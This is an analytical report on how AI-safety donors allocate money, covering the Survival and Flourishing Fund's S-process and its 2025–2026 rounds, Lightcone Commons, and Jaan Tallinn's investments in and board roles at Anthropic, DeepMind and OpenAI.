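A second recommender now joins her, also with $800,000. He cares only about X and thinks it could use $2 million. If they take turns giving, both fund X until it has $400,000. After that she prefers Y, because he is still giving to X. X ends up with $1 million and Y with $600,000. She has put three quarters of her money into Y, her second choice, and X has received twice as much as she would have given it on her own.

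If the second recommender instead wants to fund only Z, a group the first recommender considers useless, Z gets his whole $800,000. She can try to change his mind in the meetings, or persuade the donor to trust him less, but she can't vote against the grant. If grants depended on an average score instead, and one of twelve evaluators gave Z 8 points while the others gave it nothing, Z would average 0.7 and probably get no money.

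One enthusiast is therefore enough to get a proposal funded, which helps strange or unpopular ideas that a committee would drop. It also lets mistakes through, because everyone overrates a proposal now and then. When a dozen people review the same applications and the most enthusiastic reviewer decides, the winners will include many that one person overrated.

The method also doesn't always reward honesty. In the example with X and Y, the first recommender could pretend that X was worthless. The second would still give X $800,000, so the first could put all her money into Y. By her true curves, the result would be worth 8.6 million points, compared with 8.1 million if she told the truth. The meetings make this harder, because she would have to defend a view she doesn't hold in front of people who know the applicants.

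### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

In 2025 the fund recommended 88 grants totaling $34.33 million, all of it Tallinn's money. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about 86 percent went to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity and a mix of smaller causes.

Twelve recommenders took part, in three "tracks". Six worked on the Main Track. The three on the Freedom Track looked especially for work against concentrations of power, and the three on the Fairness Track looked for uses of AI that help people with little power. All twelve could fund any eligible applicant. The fund also averaged their curves to create a thirteenth recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which directs money to groups that many recommenders like moderately. The 2026 Main Round used the same design.

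| Whose recommendations | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $6–12M | $14.97M | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $2–4M | $13.99M | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2–4M | $1.80M | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | $3.58M | None | $10.40M |
| **Total** | **$10–20M** | **$34.33M** | **$14–28M** | **$63.13M** |

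The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants, 30 of which were each funded entirely by a single track, so a narrow group of supporters was often enough. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, got all of its $754,000 from the Main Track, and The Future Society, an AI policy group, got all of its $336,000 from the Freedom Track. The other recommenders didn't necessarily dislike these groups, since a recommender who sees that a group already has enough money will spend elsewhere. By contrast, FAR.AI got most of its money through averaging, with $676,000 of its $919,000 coming from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

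An applicant could ask for all or part of its grant as a "matching pledge", which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. At a rate of three to one, a group has to raise $100,000 elsewhere to collect a $300,000 pledge, while at one to two it has to raise $600,000. The software favoured applicants who accepted such terms, because it also counted the benefit of the outside money. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the 2025 total and $1.39 million of MIRI's $1.61 million. The fund hopes to make grantees less dependent on one donor, but the outside money adds to the field's total funding only if those donors would not otherwise have given it to another safety group.

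Because the curves remain in the software, the Survival and Flourishing Fund can also calculate what it would do with a larger budget. It reran the simulation with another $5 million and another $15 million, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, received $548,000 in the actual round. It would have received $220,000 more if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $1.21 million more if it had been $15 million larger. A funder whose staff judge grants one at a time would have to redo much of the work to answer the same question.

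Moskovitz joined the 2026 Main Round as second funder and supplied almost half of the money. The round nearly doubled the total and spread it over 115 grants to 114 organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Tallinn, Jed McCaleb, and the Casey and Family Foundation as funders, so Manifund and the previous section are wrong to call the 2026 round the fund's first with more than one funder.

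The Freedom Track's $31.22 million was almost eight times the upper end of its estimate. Its three recommenders directed an average of about $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million each for the Main Track's six. The donors' curves probably explain most of the gap, because recommenders in every track could choose from the same eligible applications. The money did not necessarily go to work on freedom. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applicants who had asked to be considered under freedom alone received $1.11 million.

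Applicants can't plan much around the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimates of how much it will give. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, no round from 2019 to 2024 gave less than estimated, and most gave more. A cautious estimate does little harm to groups that apply anyway, but it may discourage those that think there isn't enough money to make applying worthwhile.

### Grants that the organisers refused

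No recommender can block a grant, but Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, can. SFC says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps carry out, so it may decline to handle one if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026 it refused some grants that recommenders wanted to make. Ethan Ashkie, its chief executive, admitted on 9 September that the round's process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays.

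Part of the trouble came from a new panel of outside organisations, which SFC had invited to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants where people disagreed about the balance of benefit and harm. Nine organisations took part, and each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Early messages to speculators and recommenders described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, but it only gives advice, and SFC makes the decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls the earlier description a miscommunication, for which Ashkie takes responsibility.

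There is a good case for a veto somewhere in the S-process. Letting one enthusiast decide works well enough if a bad grant would only waste money, but if a grant could do harm, the recommender who overlooks the danger is the one most likely to fund it. SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The rule on violence is fairly narrow, but the one on public debate is much vaguer and could cover a lot of ordinary campaigning, including campaigns for the limits on AI that Tallinn lists among his priorities.

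The panel's membership makes the refusals harder to defend. SFC named four members and kept five anonymous. Three of the four, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received recommendations in 2025, so they may have been judging rivals for the same money. But organisations active in a field are the most likely to know how a project in it could backfire. SFC tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders can see who gave them. This lets members speak freely, but it means rejected applicants can't point out a conflict of interest. SFC expects to refuse more grants if AI causes more chaos in the coming years.

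In a separate dispute, three days after the results were announced on 30 September, the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher for whom it had recommended $258,000 the year before. The recommenders had assessed his research, but the fund withdrew because of public statements that it said had come to its attention after the announcement. It called them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. The fund's recommendations are not binding, so even grantees with a published recommendation cannot safely count on the money until it arrives.

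### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who helped design the S-process, has built a version that he hopes will be faster and open to more donors. His launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, explains that every funder and evaluator enters a "funding order", the order in which they would want to pay for things. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If two funders with budgets of $3 million and $1 million both want a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. This is fair to funders who state their wishes openly, but one who expects the others to pay can still save money by hiding their interest.

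In Lightcone Commons, funders can follow evaluators they trust, pick projects themselves or bring their own evaluators, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Mowshowitz is an evaluator in the first round and has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times. Some people also get a budget to make grants immediately, and the next round repays a grant if it supports the same project.

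Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3 percent, with lower fees for very large donors. On a first round of about $45 million, fees for the fifteen evaluators could reach $900,000, an average of $60,000 each. Good evaluators are scarce, so paying them seems reasonable, but a percentage fee gives them a reason to recommend spending even when waiting would be better.

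### Speed, error, bias and accountability

The S-process is the slowest method for applicants. The fund tells them to expect six to eight months, and in 2026 more than five months passed between the deadline and the recommendations. Some applicants get money sooner through speculation grants, which had already paid out $6.15 million of the money recommended in 2025. A recommender in the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process was slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but called the decisions "moderately good". The recommender estimated that they probably achieved over half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. Lightcone Commons wants to hold a round every month, but by 1 November it had published no results from its first, more than two months after applications closed.

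Fast decisions suit small grants, where a careful investigation could cost more than the mistake it prevents. A regrantor who wastes $40,000 has done limited damage, and other regrantors can choose differently. A $160 million grant justifies months of work by people who know the subject, and Coefficient's method suits it best. The S-process works best for grants between these sizes, when a proposal is large enough to warrant several readers but uncertain enough that they will disagree.

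All three methods favour people whom the judges already know. Coefficient's staff have to hear of a group before they can approach it, and an unknown applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund has to convince one of 40 speculators. Adding more evaluators helps less if they come from the same circle, and at least five of Lightcone Commons' fifteen are also speculators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators may even work for applicants. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI. Recommenders aren't allowed to fund a group if they have a conflict of interest, and almost all of MIRI's money that year came through the Freedom Track. This rule prevents the most obvious abuse, but recommenders may still think well of their colleagues' organisations.

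Outsiders can see the most on Manifund, where proposals and grants are public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each track gave each group, but not why, and three of its twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous. Coefficient's public database omits its $160 million grant to Resolution. Small donors can find few independent assessments of the grant-makers themselves. Giving What We Can, a charity that assesses grant-makers for donors, wrote in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it had approached eight potential candidates for evaluation in the field of global catastrophic risks and would have preferred to complete several evaluations in 2026. It also decided that it could not apply its earlier assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a similar remit but an altered scope and a new team.

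## Why would a donor who fears AI buy shares in AI companies?

Besides making grants, Jaan Tallinn has put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He said in that 2023 interview that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". Later, in an online discussion with critics, he described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety".

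The investment thesis is that donors worried about AI should own part of the companies that build it. It rests on three claims: a safety-minded investor takes the place of an indifferent one, an owner can influence the company, and the profits can pay for grants. Tallinn has stressed different claims at different times. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that he once told an Estonian newspaper he invests in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people. The claims need to be tested separately because some of the evidence for one counts against another.

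### Displacing other investors

Tallinn mostly means venture capital when he speaks of money that doesn't care. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies in the hope of a large profit. He thinks venture capitalists are too convinced of start-ups' benefits to treat AI as an exception. He recalled an event in San Francisco where chief executives talked about creating lots of externalities, meaning effects on people outside the deal, as if these could only be good.

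Suppose other investors would have supplied a fraction d of a donor's investment if the donor hadn't invested. The donor's investment then gives the company only (1 − d) of that amount in extra funding. If a donor invests $50 million and others would have supplied 90 percent of it, the company gets an extra $5 million. If they would have supplied only 40 percent, it gets an extra $30 million. A donor who considers the company dangerous should therefore hope that d is close to 1.

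In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, its first large round of outside investment, which raised $124 million. He thinks the company would have raised about as much from venture capitalists without him, perhaps at a better price, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. Anthropic said it would use the money to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also spoke of building "more capable" systems. Any money it raised only because of Tallinn may therefore have paid for some of both.

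Anj Midha, another early investor, remembers a much harder search. The investor podcast 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) claims that 21 of 22 venture firms turned Anthropic down. 鉅亨網's *Anthropic估值4年暴增380倍！公司如何被21家創投拒絕到上看8000億美元？*, a Taiwanese account of Midha's story, adds that the founders first wanted $500 million and had to cut their target to $100 million. It describes early supporters from effective altruism as a turning point. The story flatters Midha by showing that he saw what nearly everyone else missed, but Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* also reports that venture firms passed on the company for years because they thought its unusual structure and emphasis on safety made it a bad bet.

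Both accounts could be true. Venture firms may have refused to fund the company the founders proposed but been willing to fund a more ordinary one. Tallinn's own explanation supports this. He thinks the founders came to him because they didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, without his money Anthropic would probably have been more commercial or grown more slowly at first. Ordinary investors did come in later. The venture firm Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million Series C, and Google joined the round.

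By 2026, raising money had become much easier. Two researchers who had left Anthropic after barely a year raised $200 million for their new company at a $1 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). This is weak evidence about 2021, before ChatGPT had made investors eager, but it suggests that a donor who backs well-known researchers today will almost entirely displace money that other investors would have provided.

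The displaced money may also go to other AI companies. If a venture firm loses its place in one and buys into a competitor, the donor hasn't slowed the industry. Let s be the share of the displaced money that ends up in other AI companies. For each dollar the donor invests, the industry gains 1 − d + ds dollars. With d at 0.9 and s at 0.5, the company gains only 10 cents but the industry gains 55. A donor who worries about one reckless company can ignore this effect, but Tallinn worries about a race among several companies.

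If a donor's investment fully displaces another investor's, the company gets the same money and builds the same models, and only the owner of the shares changes. The investment then does little harm, but it does good only if the donor influences the company in a way the other investor wouldn't have, or puts the profits to better use.

### Listed shares and new shares

Most economic research on the effect of refusing to invest has looked at the shares of large listed companies. Brigitte Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Someone who buys listed shares pays the previous owner, not the company. This can help the company only indirectly, for instance by raising the share price so that the company can raise money more cheaply later.

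Two of the models she discusses show when this indirect effect could matter. In Robert Merton's 1987 model, each investor knows about only some companies and buys only those. A company that more investors know about can raise money more cheaply, so it invests more. In a 2001 model by Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, "green" investors refuse to own polluters. The remaining investors must hold more of the polluters' shares than they would like, and they pay less for those shares because of the added risk. A polluter may then clean up to win the green investors back. With realistic numbers in the model, a polluter would do so only if green investors accounted for at least 20 percent of the investment in it. Roth Tran calculates that 20 percent of the American stock market in 2015 was $5 trillion.

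Real boycotts have had mixed results. During the campaign against apartheid, several American pension funds announced that they would sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. One study found that only the first announcement lowered share prices significantly. Another found that joining the S&P 500 index, which obliges many funds to buy a company's shares, raised the share price by up to 3 percent. Roth Tran concludes that a foundation of ordinary size is unlikely to change a multi-billion-dollar company's behaviour by buying or selling its shares.

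A donor with a few million dollars of shares in a listed chipmaker can therefore stop worrying about displacement, but a Series A investor can't, because a start-up sells new shares and keeps the money. Few investors know such a company well enough to make an offer, so Merton's assumption fits Anthropic in 2021 fairly well. According to 鉅亨網, one of the venture capitalists asked what GPT-3 was, although that language model had made several of the founders' reputations. The 20 percent in the other model would take an enormous sum to reach on the stock market, but it is easy to reach in a start-up's first round. Refusing or agreeing to invest in Anthropic could therefore have mattered much more than studies of listed shares suggest.

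### What an early shareholder can ask for

An early investor negotiates rights before handing over the money. The most valuable right is usually a seat on the board. An investor can also ask for a board observer, regular information about the business, a veto over a few decisions such as the sale of the company, or the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep the same percentage stake. A safety-minded investor could add less common terms, such as a requirement that outsiders test each new model before its release.

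Whether founders accept a donor's safety terms depends on their other offers. Suppose a donor offers $100 million for 20 percent of a company, and a venture firm offers the same sum for 22 percent. The donor's offer values the company at $500 million, so the extra 2 percent is worth $10 million to the founders. They will accept the donor's terms if these cost them less than $10 million, and otherwise they will take the venture firm's offer. If they had no other offer, the donor could ask for far more.

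The harder an investor's money is to replace, the more concessions it can win from an AI company, but the more it also speeds the company up. If Tallinn is right that Anthropic could easily have raised the same sum elsewhere, he bears little blame for speeding it up, but he also had little to bargain with. If Midha is right, Tallinn had more bargaining power and bears more of the blame.

Suppose a rise in d shrinks the acceleration and the concessions by the same proportion. Then an estimate of d, how easily the company could have raised the money elsewhere, can help a donor judge how much the investment matters, but not whether it does good. That depends on whether the concessions are worth more than the acceleration.

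Founders may also prefer a donor for reasons other than price. If Anthropic's founders wanted to keep the profit motive at a distance, a patient investor offered something that venture firms did not. This is an odd kind of bargaining power, because the founders value the investor largely for leaving them alone. They would most easily accept terms they already agree with. Such terms can still be useful, since they may bind the company after the founders leave or change their minds.

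An investor's influence also fades as a company grows. Each funding round issues new shares, so an investor who starts with 10 percent and sits out five rounds that each sell 15 percent of the company ends up with about 4.4 percent. Tallinn said in 2025 that several rounds had heavily diluted the stake in Anthropic held by his investment firm, Metaplanet (Äripäev, *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025, in Estonian). Forbes estimated that he owned 1.15 percent when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to CzechCrunch. In *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an April 2026 interview published by the physicist Stephen Hsu, Tallinn said that each stakeholder had less and less say as Anthropic and its board grew.

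A company can also deliberately limit its investors' influence. Newcomer found that no venture firm owned more than 2 percent of Anthropic, and one source said the company had told investors it didn't want any of them to have outsized control. The $500 million of shares that FTX bought in Anthropic carried no votes. An investor who wants lasting influence therefore has to get it in writing at the start, before anyone knows what the company's models will be able to do.

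Tallinn did not take a board seat, the most valuable right at Anthropic. He told Hsu's podcast that he refused it because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for a director he trusted, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. He also said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

The remaining benefit is access, meaning the chance to talk to people at the company. Its value is hard to judge, since outsiders rarely learn which decisions a conversation changed. A donor can also get access without buying shares. According to Semafor, Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Amodei and others who worked there, but he never invested in OpenAI. The case for buying shares to gain a voice is strongest when the investor gets a right that a friendly donor would not have, and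 uses it.

### Shares as a hedge

Investment returns give donors more money to donate, but the timing of those returns also matters. Roth Tran's paper shows why a foundation might want to own shares in companies it opposes, a strategy she calls "mission hedging". A foundation that fights lung cancer could hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares gain value, and the foundation has more money when it has more smokers to help. If smoking declines, the shares lose value, but the foundation also needs less money.

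In her basic model, a foundation divides its endowment among several assets. A shock then changes both the amount of harmful activity and the value of the assets, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Let V be the good that one more dollar of grants would do, and r the return on AI shares minus the return on cash. V and r both depend on how fast AI develops. Moving a dollar from cash into the shares changes the expected amount of good by

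Cov(V, r) + E(V) × E(r)

E is the average over all possible futures. Cov, the covariance, is positive when V and r tend to be high in the same futures. The second term reflects the usual reason to invest, which is that a higher average return lets the foundation do more. The first term is the hedge, and it can make the shares worth buying even if they return no more than cash on average.

Suppose a donor with $100 million can hold cash or buy AI shares. There is a 1/3 chance that AI develops fast and the shares double, and a 2/3 chance that it develops slowly and they halve. On average, the shares are worth $100 million, the same as the cash. But a grant dollar does 3 units of good if AI develops fast and only 1 if it develops slowly.

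| | Fast world (probability 1/3) | Slow world (probability 2/3) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $100M does 300M units | $100M does 100M units | 167M units |
| AI shares | $200M does 600M units | $50M does 50M units | 233M units |

If grants do 3 units of good per dollar in the slow world and 1 in the fast world, cash yields 233 million units and shares yield 167 million, so the ranking reverses even though the financial returns haven't changed. The better choice therefore depends on whether grants do more good when AI moves fast.

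Tallinn says his philanthropy is "more needed" in those worlds. That seems right, but a dollar can be more needed without achieving more. Roth Tran gives two conditions under which a dollar does achieve more. One is that each additional unit of the harmful activity does more damage than the last, as when a species loses its final patch of habitat. The other is that a given sum removes a fixed proportion of the harm, as when an advertising campaign persuades the same share of smokers to quit however many there are.

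Some AI safety grants fit these conditions better than others. Training researchers takes years, and there might not be enough time if AI advances quickly. Campaigning may do better, because people listen more once the danger looks close. Tallinn told Hsu that people outside the United States had begun to contact him about Mythos, a powerful model whose release Anthropic had held back. But if AI advances quickly, other owners of AI shares will get rich too. The hedge is less useful if many of them also give to AI safety, because they will already have funded the best projects and Tallinn's extra dollars will do less good.

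The example also assumes that buying the shares does no harm. Roth Tran's fuller model subtracts any harm the investment causes, any donations the foundation loses because of damage to its reputation, and the foundation's discomfort at owning the shares. In the example, shares do 67 million more units of good than cash, as much as $40 million in cash would do on average. If the investment speeds up AI enough to do more harm than that, the donor should keep the cash.

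A donor who only wants the hedge can avoid most of this harm. Roth Tran suggests buying stock options, shares in related companies, or a basket of shares that tends to move with the objectionable company's. For AI, a donor could buy shares in listed chipmakers or companies that run data centres. These might gain less than a successful start-up if AI advances quickly, but buying them on the stock exchange would do little to fund a new competitor. Mission hedging therefore supports owning shares that rise with AI progress much more strongly than it supports financing a new frontier company.

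Tallinn put about $60 million into Anthropic, and CzechCrunch reports that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the company's IPO price, far more than a cautious donor could have planned for. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites a CNBC report that, according to people familiar with the investment, Tallinn did not expect to make a profit. If they are right, funding future grants can't have been his main reason for buying the shares, though it may still be a good reason for keeping them. The size of his earlier pledge depended on the price of Ether, which has no obvious connection with progress in AI, so AI shares are a better hedge.

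Roth Tran limits her argument to foundations that fight a particular harm. She told the American Economic Association (2019) that she was not arguing against divestment in general. A university with broad aims, for example, has no reason to hedge against climate change by owning oil companies. Donors to AI safety have a specific cause, so her argument covers them.

### Approval and conflicts of interest

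Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also writes about decision theory, had a chance to invest in Anthropic and declined. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction. He also worried that owning shares might bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour.

Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback. It had made him hesitate, and he discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. But he said he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

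Roth Tran says a foundation can address the same worry by explaining publicly that it is investing for strategic reasons and doesn't support the company. This is convincing from a cancer charity that owns tobacco shares, because nobody thinks the charity approves of smoking. The explanation is less convincing from Tallinn, who did consider Anthropic more careful than its rivals. His name, as well as his money, could help the company. He conceded that having "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. An engineer who was afraid of AI might reasonably have taken his investment as a sign that joining was safe.

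One critic suggested that when Tallinn has doubts about a company but invests because others would do so anyway, he could publish his doubts first. Potential employees would then know what to watch for, and it would be easier to hold the managers to account. Tallinn replied that he hardly ever worries that a start-up will do more harm than good, except in AI. That doesn't answer the critic, whose proposal was mainly about AI companies and would take little effort if they are the only ones that need it. Founders might reject an investor who criticised them in public. Tallinn would then lose his access and his profits, but if his money is as replaceable as he thinks, this would make little difference to how fast AI develops.

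Declining a board seat avoided a director's duties to the company, which could clash with campaigning to restrict it, but a shareholder still loses money if the campaign succeeds. Roth Tran notes that a foundation's staff may also fight a company less hard if its shares pay their salaries. Tallinn has continued to speak out. The institute he co-founded called for a six-month pause in frontier development in 2023, and he said he was disappointed that Anthropic didn't sign. But Wei Dai was worried about bias in his own thinking, which a person can have even while criticising the company and which is hard to notice in oneself.

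### When every like-minded donor invests

If several donors each reason that other investors would replace their money, together they can still give a company money it could not have raised otherwise. Suppose a company wants $100 million, and four safety-minded donors are each ready to put in $25 million. Venture firms would supply up to $40 million if donors stayed out. If only one donor stayed out, the venture firms would cover his share, so each donor concludes that his own money is fully replaceable. But if all four stayed out, the company would raise only $40 million, so their investments together add $60 million.

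Tallinn calls this a fair criticism "from the FDT perspective". Under functional decision theory (FDT), people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons by the same procedure. Tallinn uses the term loosely, to mean that one should judge a policy by what happens when all similar people adopt it. He admits that his own policy has tended to match those of the Future of Life Institute and Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in the Series A. He says he is open to improving it, as long as critics remember that founders can raise money elsewhere, that he gives more when he is richer, and that fast progress makes his giving more necessary.

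Wei Dai did not want this defence of his own decision. He doubts that anyone knows how to apply such theories to people. Donors differ in how they feel about risk, money and ethics, so one donor's choice reveals little about what another will do. He suspects that a person really decides for only a tiny group, perhaps just copies of that person in other possible worlds. He relies mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense morality.

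The four donors in the example don't need functional decision theory, however. They can talk to one another and agree on a policy, and the donors to AI safety are few and mostly know each other. Roth Tran discusses an older version of the objection, from a 1987 article on the ethics of investing by the philosopher William Irvine. He argued that an investor can't excuse a harmful purchase just because it is small if the same purchase would do damage when everyone made it. Roth Tran replies that even all the foundations with the same mission probably own too little to affect the companies they target, and that they can coordinate to keep their combined holdings small. Her reply works for tobacco and oil companies, but not for Anthropic's Series A, where a safety-minded investor led the round.

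One of Tallinn's critics thought that donors should have agreed in 2021 not to help another company enter the AI race. The critic admitted that the donors would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost the influence and the profits. How much refusing would have slowed Anthropic again depends on whether the venture firms would have changed their minds, which the donors couldn't have known in advance.

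### Uncertain effects and shares that nobody can sell

An investment can also do harm by achieving its aim. Tallinn welcomed the founding of Anthropic but also called it "proliferation", because a new competitor might speed up the race. By 2023 he thought his strategy had failed. He told Hsu that it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than to know whether the effect is good. He said grants have the same problem, since much of the technical research by AI safety groups has also made AI more capable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators repeatedly discuss this problem when they debate applications.

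This reply gives a reason not to assume that grants are safe, but it doesn't show that they are as risky as investments. A grant-maker can choose work that is unlikely to help a company build stronger models, such as research on legal liability. An investor in a frontier company directly funds stronger models and has to hope that the influence and profits will make up for it.

A more practical problem is that shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, because they have no public market and the company may limit who can buy them. When a critic asked Tallinn whether he had managed to take any profit out of Anthropic, he answered that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving. He conceded that investing in start-ups and giving away the profits "does not work too well" if dangerous AI is very close.

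The problem is worst in the fast world, where the hedge is supposed to pay. In the example with $100 million, suppose the donor can always sell in the slow world, but in the fast world has probability q of selling in time for the money to matter. The shares then do an expected 200q + 33 million units of good, compared with 167 million from cash. The donor should therefore prefer cash if q is below two thirds, even though the shares double in value in the fast world.

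Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at an initial valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to a Reuters report carried by VCCircle (*Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big*, 2026). Tallinn still couldn't sell, because a "lock-up", a common condition when a company goes public, barred early shareholders from selling for several months. More than five years after the Series A, he could not yet use that stake to fund grants. A donor who had hedged with shares in listed chipmakers could have sold them on any trading day.

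## What did donors' board seats achieve at DeepMind and OpenAI?

Tallinn had a seat on DeepMind's board in its early years, and Open Philanthropy got one on OpenAI's in 2017, when it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. If a safety-minded funder can steer an AI company from its board, these two cases should show it. Both companies also had unusual safeguards. Google promised DeepMind an ethics board, and a charity controlled OpenAI. But the founders seem to have done more than the donors to secure these safeguards, and both proved weak once they conflicted with what owners or staff wanted.

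### DeepMind: a 1 percent stake

Tallinn's fund ended up with about 1 percent of DeepMind, which would have been worth about £4 million at the reported sale price of £400 million. He took no part in the first funding round, as he pointed out in the forum thread *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, and his fund invested in the second and third. Semafor describes him as a board member as well as an early backer, so he had much better access than most 1 percent shareholders. But he had only one vote on the board, and the other shareholders hardly needed his shares to approve a sale.

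As part of its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Tallinn told the newspaper that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise. He called such boards a partial solution, and said that giving control of powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to turn out well.

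Tallinn also said he hadn't known the details of the negotiations. A sitting director would normally see the terms of a sale, so either he had left the board by then or the founders handled the talks without him. Either way, he seems to have had little say in the sale, which settled who would control DeepMind. His earlier conversations with the founders may have made them more receptive to an ethics board, but the founders had the bargaining power, because Google wanted researchers who could refuse to work for it.

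### The ethics board and the attempt to leave Google

The public learned of the ethics board only through a leak. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said that the board had met and was still educating its members about the issues. A year later DeepMind would not tell The Guardian who the members were or what they discussed. Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board meant for long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly. That is a fair reason to move slowly, but it doesn't justify the secrecy, which left outsiders unable to check whether Google was keeping its promise. DeepMind was more open about a separate board for its work with hospitals, which first met in June 2016. It named the members and said they would be unpaid and free to criticise the company publicly.

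DeepMind's founders apparently didn't think the ethics board was enough, because they spent years trying to make the company independent of Google. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the plan, and lawyers and bankers worked on it for three years. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) takes this account from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021).

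Google ended the talks in April 2021. It had promised a neutral board seven years earlier, but Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, Fudzilla (2021) reported. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was a member, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join.

The founders could not force a separation, because Google owned DeepMind and could refuse to sell. They could have resigned and started again with Hoffman's money, but they would have lost their models, many of their colleagues and access to Google's computers. Axios suggests that losing this fight may have helped Hassabis, because DeepMind has Google's profits and is not driven, as its rivals are, by the search for capital. He said in 2026 that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money. A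 laboratory under less financial pressure could in principle be more careful.

DeepMind's staff were under plenty of pressure. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes an engineer who had long worked 60-hour weeks because "it is a race". In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Tallinn had used an arms race in autonomous weapons as his example of why an ethics board was needed.

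More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked the company to reconsider the Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned, and a group in London tried to form a union. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from California, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. Google told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research, but three of its engineers saw the change as a further loss of independence.

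### OpenAI: a grant with a board seat

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. Musk was a co-founder and one of the main donors. OpenAI later said that he had given less than $45 million and that all other donors together had given more than $90 million. Kahn also lists Tallinn as an early backer, but Semafor reports that he gave OpenAI no money. Semafor is probably more reliable on this point because its article was based on an interview about his AI investments.

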